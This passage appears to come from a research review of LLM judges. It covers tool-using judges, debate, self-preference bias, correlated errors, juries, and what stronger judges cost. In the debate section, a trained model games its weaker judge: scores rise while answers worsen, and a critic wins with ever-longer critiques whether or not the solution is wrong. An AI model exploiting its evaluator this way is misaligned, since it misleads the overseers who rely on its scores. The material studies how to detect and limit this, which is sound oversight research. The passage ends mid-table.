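A judge that can use tools may not have to reach its verdict by reasoning alone. To decide whether a sorting function works, a judge without tools has to trace the code line by line. A judge that can run code can instead test the function on a list with repeated numbers, and if the output is shorter than the input, the function is wrong. A judge with a search engine can also look up the score of an old basketball game that it cannot recall.

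Tools matter even more when the evidence is not in the text. If an agent reports that it has saved a file, only the file system shows whether it did. You et al. group such cases with facts that a judge does not know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. In both, the judge has to fetch evidence before it can assess the output.

A judge that can run code still has to choose what to test, and a program may pass every test the judge chooses but fail on another input. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini seldom found a failing input, so a judge of similar ability that could run code might still have approved most of those programs. A judge that can search may also find weak evidence or misread what it finds.

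When You and colleagues compared published judges, those that used tools or several cooperating models were not consistently better than those that did not. TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge that runs code, scored 66.7% on JudgeBench. Three judges of similar size without tools scored between 64.6% and 67.7%, and four other systems with tools or cooperating models scored 45% to 52%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored about ten points higher than the best judge without tools. The systems use different underlying models, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the tools. Both benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of answers, so they are a poor test of cases where the judge has to find evidence.

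In some tasks, a much simpler program can check the outputs. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only decides whether one text follows from another. When given the source, the checker found 92.7% of the marked errors in 390 answers, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it failed on summaries, which reword their sources, and flagged 92% of the correct ones.

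Exact checks are better still where they exist. In another of their experiments, models had to follow instructions that a program could verify, such as a length limit. The models' first responses met 84% of the requirements. After one round of revision, they met 90% when the program listed the failures, 88% when a judge that had seen the instructions listed them, and 87% when the model was told only to revise. The figure fell to 70% when the complaints came from a judge that had not seen the instructions.

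### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The idea is that confirming an error is easier than finding one. A judge that would not notice a missing case in a proof may be able to confirm the gap once a debater points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarize the main results from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge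 lacked. Both studies found that debate worked better than a single adviser, but the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in which the judge saw all the material, and adding a critic helped in three. A critic helped only when it was more accurate than the judge and the judge checked its objections. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no benefit.

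In the three successful pairs, the judge with a critic was about as accurate as the critic alone, so an evaluator with a stronger critic could use it as the judge. Pairing a weaker judge with a critic is more useful when no separate stronger model exists. In these experiments, the same model wrote the answer and criticized it, so its criticism helped a weaker judge catch errors the model itself had made.

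Carro and colleagues tested both people and models as judges. Each of 507 people chose between two statements on a little-known scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than guessing, while advice from a single model made no significant difference. Weaker models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help.

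Debate may help more during training, when a generator has time to learn what its judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge worked alone, its scores kept rising while the model's answers got worse. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

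The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also makes complicated errors harder to explain.

### Rating code for readability

The fourth premise is false for tasks where someone can write down the correct answer, attach the source or run a decisive test. None of these is possible when the task is to rate how readable code is. A sample of readable code is only one good version among many, like a reference summary. No document records how readable a program is, and running the program shows only whether it works.

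*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. To improve the judge, a second model rewrote its rubric for six rounds, but the gains levelled off. The judge tended to reward clear names and tidy structure and to overlook faults that would appear only when the code ran. A rubric that listed signs of readable code might well have encouraged this.

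In an early version of the system, the second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every program. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so by this measure, the 3s were slightly more accurate than the judge's ratings.

This is one engineer's account, based on 54 collections of code. Senior engineers rated 15 of them, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39. The judge belonged to a leading model family released in 2026, so choosing a capable model was evidently not enough.

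Debate is the one substitute that might still help with such tasks. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could point out a hidden flaw in an experimental plan or an inconsistency in a piece of writing, but they have not tested this. Training the judge on human verdicts has better evidence behind it, having worked for Vicuna-13B. But it requires enough verdicts of the right kind, and a small set of expert ratings may not be enough.

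## Whether stronger judges are less biased

When no reference, source or test can settle a verdict, such as whether code is readable, the verdict depends on the judge's preferences, and a judge may prefer its own writing. If this self-preference were greater in stronger judges, it could cancel part of the benefit of using them, contrary to the fifth premise.

A judge that picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 problems where exactly one of the two is correct. Its own answer is correct on 95 problems, and it picks that answer on 93 of them. On the other five, where its own answer is wrong, it still picks that answer four times, or 80% of the time. Only ground truth can show which of the 97 choices in its own favor were correct.

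In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, factual knowledge and coding. Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. In maths and factual knowledge, more capable models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

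### Another model's wrong answer

A judge that got a question wrong may also fail to recognize the right answer, even when another model wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates this inability from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It counts the judge's preference for its own answer as self-preference only to the extent that it exceeds the judge's preference for the other model's answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, this removed about 90% of the apparent bias.

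The remainder tended to be larger in larger models. These are the MMLU results for the smallest and largest model tested in each family.

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
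| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | −5.9 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | +0.9 points |

The large models made few mistakes, so the figure for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 50 questions. The pattern was also less regular in maths and coding. A large model's wrong answers might simply be more convincing than those used for comparison, but Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only models of similar ability.

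The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially judges trained to reason at length. With the other study's new control, ordinary step-by-step reasoning had an inconsistent benefit, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first. Reasoning may have helped mainly by letting judges find the right answer.

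### Judges of open-ended answers

Without an answer key, researchers can test for bias using pairs of equally good answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and answers within a quarter of a point counted as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

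Capability did not predict whether a model favoured its own answers. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% from pairs it had not written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Among the 13 models that could reliably tell much better answers from much worse ones, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four favoured other models' answers by as much, and three were close to neutral.

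The baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for judges that prefer a particular style. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers from any source would still appear to favour itself. The result is therefore better evidence that capable judges differ widely than that any one of them recognizes its own work.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This change of prompt reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers.

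Newer models show self-preference more consistently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

| Model | Average rank of its answers | Places by which it ranked them higher than others did |
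|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures imply that it ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

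Ansari and colleagues conclude that the bias does not vary with the quality of a model's answers, but their measure limits how much bias a highly ranked model can show. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could move its own answers up by only about one place, which it did almost every time. Its figure of 0.97 therefore does not show that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges' rankings are also not ground truth, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the rest may sometimes have been right.

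Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The judges ranked the answers without seeing the models' names, and when the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges must be responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

The fifth premise is therefore wrong if it means that a judge's strength prevents self-preference. But this bias matters only when a judge scores its own outputs or similar ones, so an evaluator may be able to avoid it by choosing a different judge.

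### Strength and independence

A judge is independent of a generator if the two tend to make different mistakes. Independence is separate from strength, because a much stronger judge can share the generator's blind spots, and a weaker one may not.

A judge is often not independent of other models from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each model's verdict on its own answer. Together with the earlier average of 1.22, it implies that a model ranked answers from the other model in its family about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, and its own about 1.4 places higher. Replacing a judge with the other model in its family would therefore have removed little of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*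 (2026) reports a similar tendency in judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the related model.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection.

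Some of this overlap in errors comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Some may come from mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models would give the same right answer and be marked wrong. But a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will mark it correct, whatever made that option tempting. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones.

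Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. If such models agree on 80% of questions and a real pair agrees on 90%, the pair's similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

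Nine judge models marked 39 models' answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

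Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger judge may therefore be less independent. Their models, like those of Kim and colleagues, are from 2025 or earlier, so the overlap could be different among today's best models.

### Four judges for one generator

A developer evaluating a mid-sized model could judge its outputs with the same model, a larger model from the same family, or another developer's model that is equally capable or stronger.

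The evidence is least favorable when a model judges its own outputs. On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less accurate at judging pairs made from its own answers than at judging other pairs. A model may still catch its own arithmetic slips, but it is likely to miss an error that comes from something false it learned.

A larger model from the same family as the generator is more capable, so it should catch some errors that the generator makes for lack of skill. But it may share the generator's tendencies and some of its training data, which may partly explain why better solvers in Lu and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers from closely related models. Using a judge from the same family is especially risky when ranking models, because it may raise the scores of one developer's models and not the others'.

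A different model that is only as capable as the generator can sometimes be the better judge, as GPT-4o was on those pairs. The comparison favoured GPT-4o, though, because the pairs came from questions that Claude had answered inconsistently. According to a theorem by Dorner and colleagues, a judge that is no more accurate than the generator can save at most half of the human labels.

The most evidence supports using a stronger model from another developer as the judge, though better solvers in Lu and colleagues' study accepted only slightly fewer wrong answers from unrelated families. None of these studies compares all four choices on the same outputs with an answer key, so the ranking is an inference from separate results. The least certain choice is between a stronger model from the generator's own family and a model from another family that is only as strong as the generator. It probably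 depends on whether the generator's errors come mainly from lack of skill or from habits that its family shares.

### When two strong judges agree

An evaluator might use two strong judges and trust an output that both accept. The value of their agreement depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a generator produces 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, and each judge accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. In the last row, among the outputs the first judge accepted, the second accepts 98% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

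| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 722 | 18 | 2.4% |
| Two judges, overlapping errors | 745 | 48 | 6.1% |

The second judge removes more than two-thirds of the false passes if the two judges' errors are independent, but only a fifth if their errors overlap. In the latter case, the evaluator pays for two judges but learns little more than from one. Disagreement is still useful, because it shows that at least one judge is wrong. Overlapping errors can also weaken a cascade, because the stronger judge may repeat the weaker judge's errors.

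More judges don't solve the problem. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

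Other panels have given similar results by the same kind of measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges were worth about two votes in three language tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes. Different models in that study still shared many errors, with an average error correlation of 0.24. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so even near-identical judges did not make all the same errors.

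### Juries of smaller judges

A jury pools the verdicts of several judges, usually from different developers, and is the main alternative to a single stronger judge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a jury of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. Each judge decided whether outputs matched reference answers. The jury's chance-corrected agreement with people ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across three sets of questions, and GPT-4's from 0.63 to 0.84. The jury cost less than a seventh as much. Its errors also varied less across the models being judged, so no single developer's models benefited as much from bias in their favor.

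The comparison supports juries in general less than it seems to. Haiku alone did almost as well as the jury on two sets of questions and slightly better on the third. GPT-4's lowest score, 0.63, rose to 0.73 when the prompt told it not to overthink. The judges also had a reference answer in the prompt, so they had little need for a stronger model's extra ability. Verga and colleagues did not test juries on maths or reasoning, where a judge often has to work out the verdict itself.

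A jury's result also depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. If four judges give an answer 3 out of 10 and a faulty fifth judge gives it 10, the average is 4.4, but the median is still 3. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, recommend averages that resist such outliers. They prove that one judge failing in a consistent direction can distort an ordinary average, however large the jury. The ordinary average is better when the errors are only random noise. No way of averaging helps when most of the jury makes the same mistake.

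Choosing less similar judges may help more than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with juries of the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised the juries' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made their errors more varied. The researchers picked and tested the juries on the same items, so some of the gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

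Some juries accept an output only if every member does. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on database queries that models wrote in response to 82 plain-language requests. They ran each query on ten test databases and counted it as correct only if it always returned the right result. The six best of 15 open models then judged their own and one another's queries in every possible jury of one to six members.

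The best single judges had a balanced accuracy of just under 70%. Some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best unanimous juries of two or three judges did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Five of the six generators answered almost every request correctly, so the false pass rates are based on a small number of wrong queries.

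Which models were on a jury mattered as much as how many there were. Juries with the two GPT-OSS models were often among the best, while weaker models tended to make a jury worse. The strongest models judged their own queries well, but Code Llama did no better than chance at judging its own. Ullah and Serwadda therefore advise developers to test a jury on queries from the model they use.

When a jury must be unanimous to accept an output, each added judge can reject a wrong output that the others missed, but it can also reject a correct one. If five judges each accept 95% of correct outputs and err independently, together they accept only 77%. Adding judges also reduces the number of wrong outputs accepted by less than it would if their errors were independent, because some errors are missed by every judge. Rejecting correct outputs creates extra work if a person reviews everything the jury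 rejects, but if the jury's verdicts are used as the score, a model that is correct 90% of the time appears to be correct only about 70% of the time.

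## What a stronger judge costs and what it buys

A stronger judge may avoid errors and still not be worth its price. The most expensive judge that Li, Miao and colleagues tested in September 2026 cost 277 times as much per judgment as the cheapest. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how many errors the stronger judge avoids and how much harm each would have done.

### Fees and accuracy

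Thirteen of the seventeen judges in that comparison were commercial services that charge by use, and the researchers ran the other four themselves. Each language model received the same instructions and material, and returned a verdict with a probability for each option but no explanation. The tests included 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and 3,000 short answers from HaluEval that the judge had to check against supplied evidence.

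The fees are averages over 120 judgments, 40 from each of these benchmarks, and include any reasoning the companies bill for. Most of the reasoning models ran at a low setting, so a higher one would cost more and might be more accurate. The table shows nine of the judges.

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | RewardBench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
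| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.95 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | $4.81 | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 92.5% | 93.1% |

On RewardBench, the cheapest and most expensive judges have the same accuracy. On JudgeBench, every judge in the table that costs more than $4 scores at least 87%, and every cheaper one scores below 80%. Even there, a high price doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since Qwen3.8 cost between $3 and $5 and scored 74.3%.

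The most expensive judge, GPT-6 Astra, costs twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol but was 1.1 points less accurate over all 4,850 judgments on the three benchmarks. On JudgeBench alone, the two tied on accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 0.9% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

JEV, a service from TypeSafe AI, is cheap because it returns only probabilities and the company charges only for input text. It is also fast, with a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6. Six open models with the same design matched JEV's overall accuracy to within sampling error, so evaluators who want a cheap judge of this kind don't depend on one company. The open models have no fee per judgment, but someone has to pay for the graphics processor that runs them.

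### Which skills the extra money buys

Li, Miao and colleagues also grouped the pairs and answers by the skill they test, adding pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in different styles.

| Skill | JEV | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% | −2.2 points |
| Facts checked against a source | 87.3% | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% | +7.0 |
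| Instruction following | 82.3% | 89.9% | +7.6 |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% | +12.9 |
| Maths | 81.8% | 96.2% | +14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% | +27.6 |

JEV falls behind the other judge when it has to work out the verdict rather than find it in the text. This is true even within a single skill, such as judging code. On RewardBench's code pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text, both judges were right at least 99% of the time. On JudgeBench's code pairs, where the judge has to trace what a program does, JEV was 21 points behind.

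Style also affected GPT-6's judgments less than JEV's. When the two answers in an RM-Bench pair had the same style, JEV chose the right one 85.4% of the time and GPT-6 91.8%. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, JEV's accuracy fell to 76.6% and GPT-6's to 90.1%.

How much a stronger judge helps depends on how difficult the judgments are. The researchers sorted the 4,850 judgments by how many of the other thirteen language models got them wrong. On the 3,286 that all thirteen got right, JEV and GPT-6 were both right more than 99% of the time. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, each was right only 9.6% of the time, though many of those labels are questionable. Nearly all of GPT-6's advantage came from the 614 judgments that three to nine of the other models got wrong.

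An evaluator who sends every judgment to GPT-6 therefore pays the full fee each time but gets a better verdict mainly on about one in eight. With a cascade, the evaluator tries to pay for the stronger judge only on those judgments.

Paying more for a judge may barely improve its accuracy when it lacks the information it needs. In another test, judges had to say whether 200 replies to general requests contained false claims, with no source to check them against. Guessing would have scored 50%. JEV was correct on 53.5% of the replies, GPT-4.1 mini on about 54%, and GPT-5.4, which costs twelve times as much as GPT-4.1 mini, on about 56%. The researchers did not run GPT-6 on these replies.

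### The price of an avoided error

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-6 as the judge costs an extra $11.79 per 1,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 makes 291 fewer errors per 1,000 judgments, so avoiding each error costs about 4 cents. On RewardBench, it makes only 34 fewer, so avoiding each error costs about 35 cents.

| Change of judge | Extra fee per 1,000 | Price per error avoided, RewardBench | Price per error avoided, JudgeBench |
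|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.70 | 15 cents | 2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-6 Astra | $11.79 | 35 cents | 4 cents |
| JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.04 | $1.51 | 4 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | $6.10 | No errors avoided | No errors avoided |

The value of a stronger judge depends on which judge it replaces. Any replacement looks like good value next to GPT-4.1 mini, but JEV is both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on these benchmarks. On RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol makes only about four fewer errors per 1,000 than JEV, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

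These prices use the same average fee for both benchmarks, although JudgeBench's texts are longer and cost more to judge. Based on the totals Li, Miao and colleagues report, GPT-6 cost about $8.50 per 1,000 judgments on RewardBench and about $24 on JudgeBench. At those rates, switching from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-6 costs about 24 cents per avoided error on RewardBench and 8 cents on JudgeBench. Avoiding an error still costs less on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but the difference is threefold instead of ninefold.

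Mistakes in the benchmark's labels can also hide part of a stronger judge's advantage. According to RewardBench's labels, JEV and GPT-6 are equally accurate, so paying for GPT-6 would not reduce errors. But the researchers also rechecked part of the benchmark by hand, without seeing the labels or which judge had given which verdict. The two judges disagreed on 29 of 400 pairs. The researchers sided with GPT-6 on 17 of these and with JEV on five, and found no clear winner in the other seven.

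GPT-6 therefore leads by 3 points, at a price of about 28 cents per avoided error. This estimate is rough because there were so few disagreements. The researchers' 95% interval for the lead is 0.8 to 5.3 points, which puts the price between 16 cents and just over a dollar.

### When to pay for the stronger judge

Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of verdicts that the cheaper and the stronger judge get wrong, f₁ and f₂ their fees per judgment, and h the harm done by one wrong verdict, in dollars. The stronger judge is worth its price when

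(e₁ − e₂) × h > f₂ − f₁

If the stronger judge makes fewer errors, this is the same as

h > (f₂ − f₁) / (e₁ − e₂)

The right-hand side is the price of avoiding one error. If a wrong verdict on a JudgeBench-like task causes more than about 8 cents of harm, GPT-6 is a better choice than GPT-4.1 mini, though GPT-5.6 Sol may be even better.

The formula does not depend on the number of outputs, because a larger job raises the cost of judging and the number of errors avoided in the same proportion. High volume alone is therefore not a reason to choose a cheap judge, though a cheap judge suits a large job when each error does little harm.

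When false passes and false fails do different amounts of harm, as they often do, the evaluator has to count them separately. On HaluEval, JEV rejected 80.1% of the answers labelled wrong and GPT-6 rejected 79.6%. GPT-6's small advantage came entirely from accepting more of the correct answers, 97.1% compared with 94.4%. By these labels, someone who cared only about false passes would gain nothing by paying for GPT-6. But when the researchers rechecked part of HaluEval, they found that the evidence supported many of the answers labelled wrong.

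### A release decision

When the judgments inform a single release decision, the evaluator compares the total extra fee with the reduced risk of getting that decision wrong. Suppose a developer judges 2,000 outputs from a new model on difficult tasks. At the JudgeBench fee, GPT-6 costs about $47 more than GPT-4.1 mini. If releasing a bad model would cost $100,000, the stronger judge pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that mistake by at least one in 2,100.

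A stronger judge can lower that risk only if the decision is close or the cheaper judge's score is badly wrong. Model B, for example, was correct 80% of the time, but its judge scored it at 92.6%, enough to pass a limit of 10% failures. A judge that caught 75% of its errors and accepted as many correct outputs as the first judge would have scored it at 81%, and the developer would have held it back. But if model B had been correct only 30% of the time, even the first judge would have scored it at 86.6%, so the developer would have held it back with either judge.

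The judge's fee is also small compared with the cost of human labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives $5 as a typical cost per human judgment. If an evaluator combines some human labels with a judge's verdicts on 10,000 other outputs, GPT-6 would cost $118 more than GPT-4.1 mini at the average fees, about the cost of 24 human labels.

The earlier example needed 1,540 labels. A judge no more accurate than the model could save at most half of them, and one that made half as many mistakes could save at most three-quarters. The stronger judge could therefore save up to 385 more labels, worth $1,925. The real saving may be far smaller, but saving 24 more labels would cover the fee.

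### A million training examples

Filtering a million training examples would cost $44 with JEV, $390 with GPT-4.1 mini, $6,087 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $12,182 with GPT-6. If the judges make errors at the same rates as on RewardBench, GPT-6 would get 34,000 fewer verdicts wrong than GPT-4.1 mini, at an extra cost of 35 cents per error avoided.

When a judge filters data, an error seldom does much harm. The developer can replace a good example that was rejected, perhaps for a cent, and a bad example that was accepted is only one among a million. For ordinary chat data, JEV is a better choice than GPT-6 because it makes about as few errors for less than half a percent of the price.

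The costs and savings are closer for difficult maths or code. At JudgeBench's error rates, GPT-5.6 Sol gets 145,000 fewer verdicts wrong than JEV, at about 4 cents per error avoided, or perhaps twice that with longer texts. Replacing an example could cost more than that if it contains a long worked solution that is expensive to produce.

The rule understates the harm when a judge makes the same mistake many times. If a filter keeps elaborately written wrong answers, the model trained on them may learn to write that way. JEV's errors on RM-Bench tend to be of this kind, so their combined harm could exceed the sum of their individual harms.

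A developer can find out cheaply whether a task is more like RewardBench or JudgeBench. Li, Miao and colleagues tried JEV and GPT-6 on two new sets of difficult pairs, starting with 100 labelled pairs from each. GPT-6 led by 12.5 points on the first sample and 17 on the second, and by 10 and 24 points on the remaining pairs. A sample of 100 was too small to measure the gap precisely, but it showed that JEV alone was much weaker. At $5 per label, a test of that size costs $500.

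### Better instructions for a cheaper judge

An evaluator can also spend a little more on a cheap judge. Soumik (2026) tried several ways of reducing bias in five judges, in a study that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Thakur and colleagues' work on trivia questions. In the most successful method, the judge scored both answers on five criteria, reasoned step by step before choosing, and then repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order. If its two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

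On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the mid-priced Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time with these changes, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, reached 69.5% with the same method, at about 15 times the cost. The difference is six comparisons, well within sampling error, so the result shows only that the cheaper judge was about as good.

With a plain prompt, Claude agreed with people 58.0% of the time on this task, and Flash agreed 63.5% of the time. Because Claude had no advantage over Flash to begin with, the result is weak evidence that better instructions can make up for a lack of ability.

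The order reversed on LLMBar, a set of questions where the worse answer is superficially attractive. Claude scored 87.0% and Flash 83.0%, each with its best method. The combined method was no longer the best for either, and asking twice made every judge worse because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. One answer is always better on LLMBar, whereas people sometimes vote for a tie on MT-Bench.

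It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing bias. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing the formatted version), Claude scored 0.68 with a plain prompt and 0.73 with the combined method. Its agreement with people rose by 11.5 points even though this bias did not shrink.

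*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured the cost of a more direct correction, which models a judge's biases and adjusts for them when ranking items. With this correction, the small GPT-4o-mini found 89% of the top items for about 1.4 cents. GPT-5.1 found 93% for about 28 cents and all of them for about 42 cents. For a single ranking, saving 41 cents doesn't justify missing a tenth of the top items, but over 100,000 rankings the smaller model would save about $40,000.

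### Asking the same judge several times

A judge often gives the same answer different scores on different occasions, and averaging several scores reduces this noise. If a judge's scores are too high by an average of β and vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error after k calls is

β² + σ²/k

With β = 1 and σ = 1.5, the error is 3.25 after one call and 1.28 after eight. It never falls below 1, because repeating the call does not remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

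*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested repeated scoring on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge scored each question's four answers separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and a judgment counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score. The models did not reason before scoring. Costs are relative to one round of scoring with GPT-5.4.

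| Judge and method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
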